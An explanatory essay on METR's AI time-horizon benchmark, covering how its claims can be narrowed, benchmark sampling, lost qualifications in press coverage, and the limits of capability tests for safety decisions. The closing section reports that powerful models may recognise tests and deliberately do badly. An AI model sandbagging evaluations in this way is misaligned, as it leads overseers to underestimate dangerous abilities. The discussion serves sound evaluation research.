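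Researchers with a choice between a colleague and an agent seem to be choosing the agent more often. The drop in questions doesn't prove that the agents' answers are right, and the 72% success rate for technical questions in November suggests that many aren't. The information needed to repair an internal system is often in code and logs that an agent can read, unlike the wishes of someone considering a job offer.

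## How evaluators defend and narrow the claim

METR says on its results page that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an AI can do every intellectual task that a person new to the work can do in two hours. It explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that it found very different horizons in other domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

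Both reasons concern the domain, but the answer would be the same if all two-hour tasks were software tasks, because a model with a two-hour horizon should fail about half of them. METR explains this under a different question, so someone who reads only the first answer could conclude that the claim is true within software. None of these reasons depends on the tasks being long, and the domain problem is just as serious for four-minute tasks.

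METR publishes no 99% horizon, partly because it is hard to design very short tasks and to time people on them reliably. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues write that measuring success rates of 95% or more requires tasks that "cover the population of tasks they are meant to represent". Without a full list of the tasks people find easy, nobody can check whether a sample covers them.

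### Making the claim smaller

Evaluators can make the claim defensible by naming the domain it covers, as Kwa and colleagues did when they added "Software" to the title of their paper's NeurIPS version. The narrower claim, about average success on software tasks like METR's, is well supported, but it doesn't extend to law or nursing.

Software work includes far more than METR's suite covers. None of the original tasks needed a mouse, for example. Task length also doesn't seem to predict models' success in some software work. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, contains about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with their real prices. Price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that he still doesn't know why.

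Evaluators can also state the success rate, as METR does with its 50% and 80% horizons. This narrower claim doesn't tell users whether they can hand a task over, which many of them want to know. Kwa warned that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

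The remaining claim is about average success on the suite, and it is better supported at 50% than at 80%. As Kwa pointed out, the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, and a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

A third restriction limits the claim to self-contained tasks. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. This excludes the many requests that are quick only for someone who already knows the background, such as most of Epoch AI's emails.

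METR's messiness ratings give some idea of how much else this restriction leaves out. On a scale from 0 to 16, the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points. That may overstate the effect, because the researchers chose which features to rate partly by whether they expected them to cause trouble for current models. Very few of the short tasks had high scores, so the suite contains little evidence about quick but messy work. The narrowed claim covers tasks with complete instructions and a clear test of success.

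### Claiming only a trend

Kwa narrows the claim more in his note, from how long a task models can do to how fast that length is growing. He wrote it nine months after the original study, when horizons had grown about sixfold. He often saw people misinterpret the results, and he thought many overstated how precise the measurements were.

Kwa's example was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A suite that is too easy, for example, lengthens all their horizons.

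Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which horizons on software and research tasks double every six to seven months, and by the resulting forecast of a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in about 2030. An appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* shows why errors in the horizons themselves have little effect on such a forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of 167 hours, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching 167 hours would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas if each doubling took twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

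A forecaster can therefore tolerate a large error in the estimate of today's horizon. But the trend doesn't show whether today's models can do four-minute tasks, because it is compatible with a success rate of either 80% or 99% on those tasks. Evaluators who defend only the trend can keep METR's forecast, but they give up the claim about short tasks entirely.

The trend has critics too. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR has no human completion times for most of the longer tasks, so it estimates them. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

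Naam's evidence bears more directly on real work, but it covers only one company and a few months. At Kwa's long-run rate, a horizon would grow by only about 50% in four months, and a change in the tasks people delegate could easily hide that growth. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against the faster growth many forecasters now assume than against Kwa's rate.

### Reasons to generalise

METR's research also contains reasons to think the results apply beyond the sample. The most direct is that the time a task takes people predicts how often models complete it. Across the original suite, a straight-line fit to the logarithm of task length explained about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates (R² ≈ 0.8).

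This is good evidence that models, on average, do worse on longer tasks. But the suite's tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings, and a trend over such a wide range can be strong even if length hardly matters within a narrow one. If task lengths were spread evenly over the 17 doublings, and success rates were equally scattered around the trend line at every length, then length would explain only about 5% of the variation among tasks of one to four minutes. The other 95% would come from whatever else makes one short task harder than another, and a claim about nearly all short tasks depends on those other factors.

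Another argument is that models have a shared ability that affects many kinds of task. In a footnote to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues wrote that their forecast was about software and not general intelligence. But they added that an AI with a one-month horizon "may be significantly generally capable", because performance in different areas has been correlated in the past.

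Such correlations show that scores tend to rise together, but not how high the scores are. Suppose five successive models score 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% on one test, and 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% on another. The correlation is 0.999, yet the best model still fails three-quarters of the second test. A shared ability makes it reasonable to expect a model that improves on one test to improve on others, but not to pass nearly all of their tasks.

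The scores may also rise together partly because developers train models in similar ways for many tests. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The method works best when a computer can check the answer and is harder to use when success is poorly defined. Scores on tests with checkable answers could therefore rise together while performance on quick tasks that need judgment lags.

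Kwa and colleagues also report that, across the tasks in METR's suite, the average correlation between different models' results was about 0.73. This means that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. It doesn't show that ability on one kind of task carries over to another. If a dozen models pass the same short tasks, their results are far from a dozen independent pieces of evidence, because the models may all fail the same untested tasks.

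METR found similar growth in time horizons across several domains, which is a reason to expect average performance to improve in unmeasured domains too. But horizons were far shorter in computer use than in software, so a high success rate in one domain doesn't guarantee one in another.

### How benchmarks choose their tasks

METR is unusually open about the limits of its sample. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how well other benchmarks support their creators' claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out those that didn't fit, leaving 522. Then 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

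In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the creators used convenience sampling for all the tasks, meaning they used data that was easy to get. Another 27.0% used it for some of their tasks, for a total of 39.3%. (The paper's recommendations give 27.0% as the total, which doesn't match its results.) Only 7.0%, or about 31 benchmarks, relied entirely on random samples from a defined set of possible tasks. Just 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results.

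These figures are approximate because most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But even if the true share of fully random samples were twice as high, very few benchmarks would meet the conditions for a simple bound on the failure rate.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define what they want to measure, state what they leave out, and keep other skills from affecting the score. They should choose representative tasks, preferably by random sampling or by stratified sampling, which draws separately from each kind of task. They should also acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether models have already seen the tasks, report uncertainty, analyse errors, and justify the link between the test and the claim.

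One of their examples shows how taking tasks from a convenient source can hide failures on easy ones. AIME, a school mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how well it does arithmetic with larger numbers, which is difficult for language models but easy for anyone with a pocket calculator.

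Bean and colleagues also considered GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics, but they wanted more clarity when people use it to make claims about "logical reasoning". Extending METR's horizons from software tasks to tasks in general requires the same care.

The review covers conference papers only up to 2024, so it doesn't include METR's study, which appeared in March 2025. The study follows several of the review's recommendations, including reporting error bars, analysing failures and listing how its tasks differ from real work. Its main weakness by these standards is that its tasks weren't drawn from a defined population.

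### What happened to the qualifications

Marcus and Davis thought METR's paper mostly described its scope responsibly, but they accused METR of dropping "the careful qualifications and nuance" in its blog post and tweets, which others then amplified. They cited a social media prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour.

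The post partly deserves the charge. Its summary predicts that AI will complete "software tasks" that take people days or weeks, but its conclusion predicts that AI will carry out "month-long projects", without naming a domain or a success rate. However, METR also wrote there that agents couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Much of an assistant's work is quick tasks, so this almost directly contradicts the broad claim.

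More importantly, the post gives its "almost 100%" figure for tasks under four minutes without a warning that appears in the paper. According to a note in the paper, HCAST tasks mostly take longer than four minutes, while METR aimed for SWAA tasks of 2 to 15 seconds, and the gap between them limits METR's ability to measure horizons in that range. The post's figure probably rests mostly on SWAA results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 100% on SWAA, to the nearest percent, and 58% on HCAST.

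Later summaries often leave out the success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's score as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", before setting out METR's procedure. SWAA consists of multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, but Epoch AI describes it as small tasks that involve operating computer software, so a reader could easily think METR had tested the kind of work in OSWorld.

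Lee listed models alongside the length of task they "could complete", such as four minutes for GPT-4, without mentioning the 50% success rate. A New York Times article in The Indian Express described the horizon as the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably", though few people would call a 50% success rate reliable.

Lee gave METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quoted David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy". The New York Times noted that the tasks cover only programming and AI research. But both articles left out the success rate, even though the clarifications in Kwa's note and METR's list of answers had already been published.

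In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin praises METR for being open about how unrealistic its tasks are. He criticizes the reposts for using the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR can't control what other people write, but it could include the domain and success rate in every sentence that gives a horizon, including in the conclusions of its posts.

### Showing that a model can't do something

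Many AI companies have promised to use tests of their models' abilities to decide which safeguards to put in place. In these tests, a low score can be reassuring. For example, a company may want to show that its model can't carry out a cyberattack without help.

A success shows that the model can do that task, provided the scoring is right and the model didn't cheat. A failure may only mean that the evaluators used the wrong prompt, tools or settings. Finding the prompt, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and Kwa and colleagues found that it can make a very large difference. They spent two to three engineer-weeks on o1 and the same on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made only minor changes for other models. They therefore called their results "a reasonable lower bound" and warned that some models might be more capable.

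A lower bound is cautious evidence for a claim about what a model can do, but risky evidence for a claim that the model is safe, because its true ability may be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose almost fivefold with a change of settings. If the benchmark's games had tested a dangerous ability, the first score would have greatly understated it.

Running each task only a few times causes a similar problem. METR usually runs a model six times on each task, and six failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 39%. At that rate, someone who could try five times and recognise a success would succeed about 92% of the time. Extra attempts may also be cheap, since more than 80% of successful runs in METR's original study cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor safety limit for any task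 where one success in several attempts is enough to cause harm.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The New York Times article reports that researchers have seen the most powerful models recognise tests, which makes their abilities harder to measure. If a model deliberately does badly, repeating the test won't reveal what it can do.

The sample must also represent the tasks that the safety claim covers. If a company tests its model on ten kinds of cyberattack but leaves out the one the model is best at, its ten failures are weak evidence about the risk. Failures on easy tasks from another field are even weaker evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3's games but did very well on METR's tasks, some of which involve cybersecurity.
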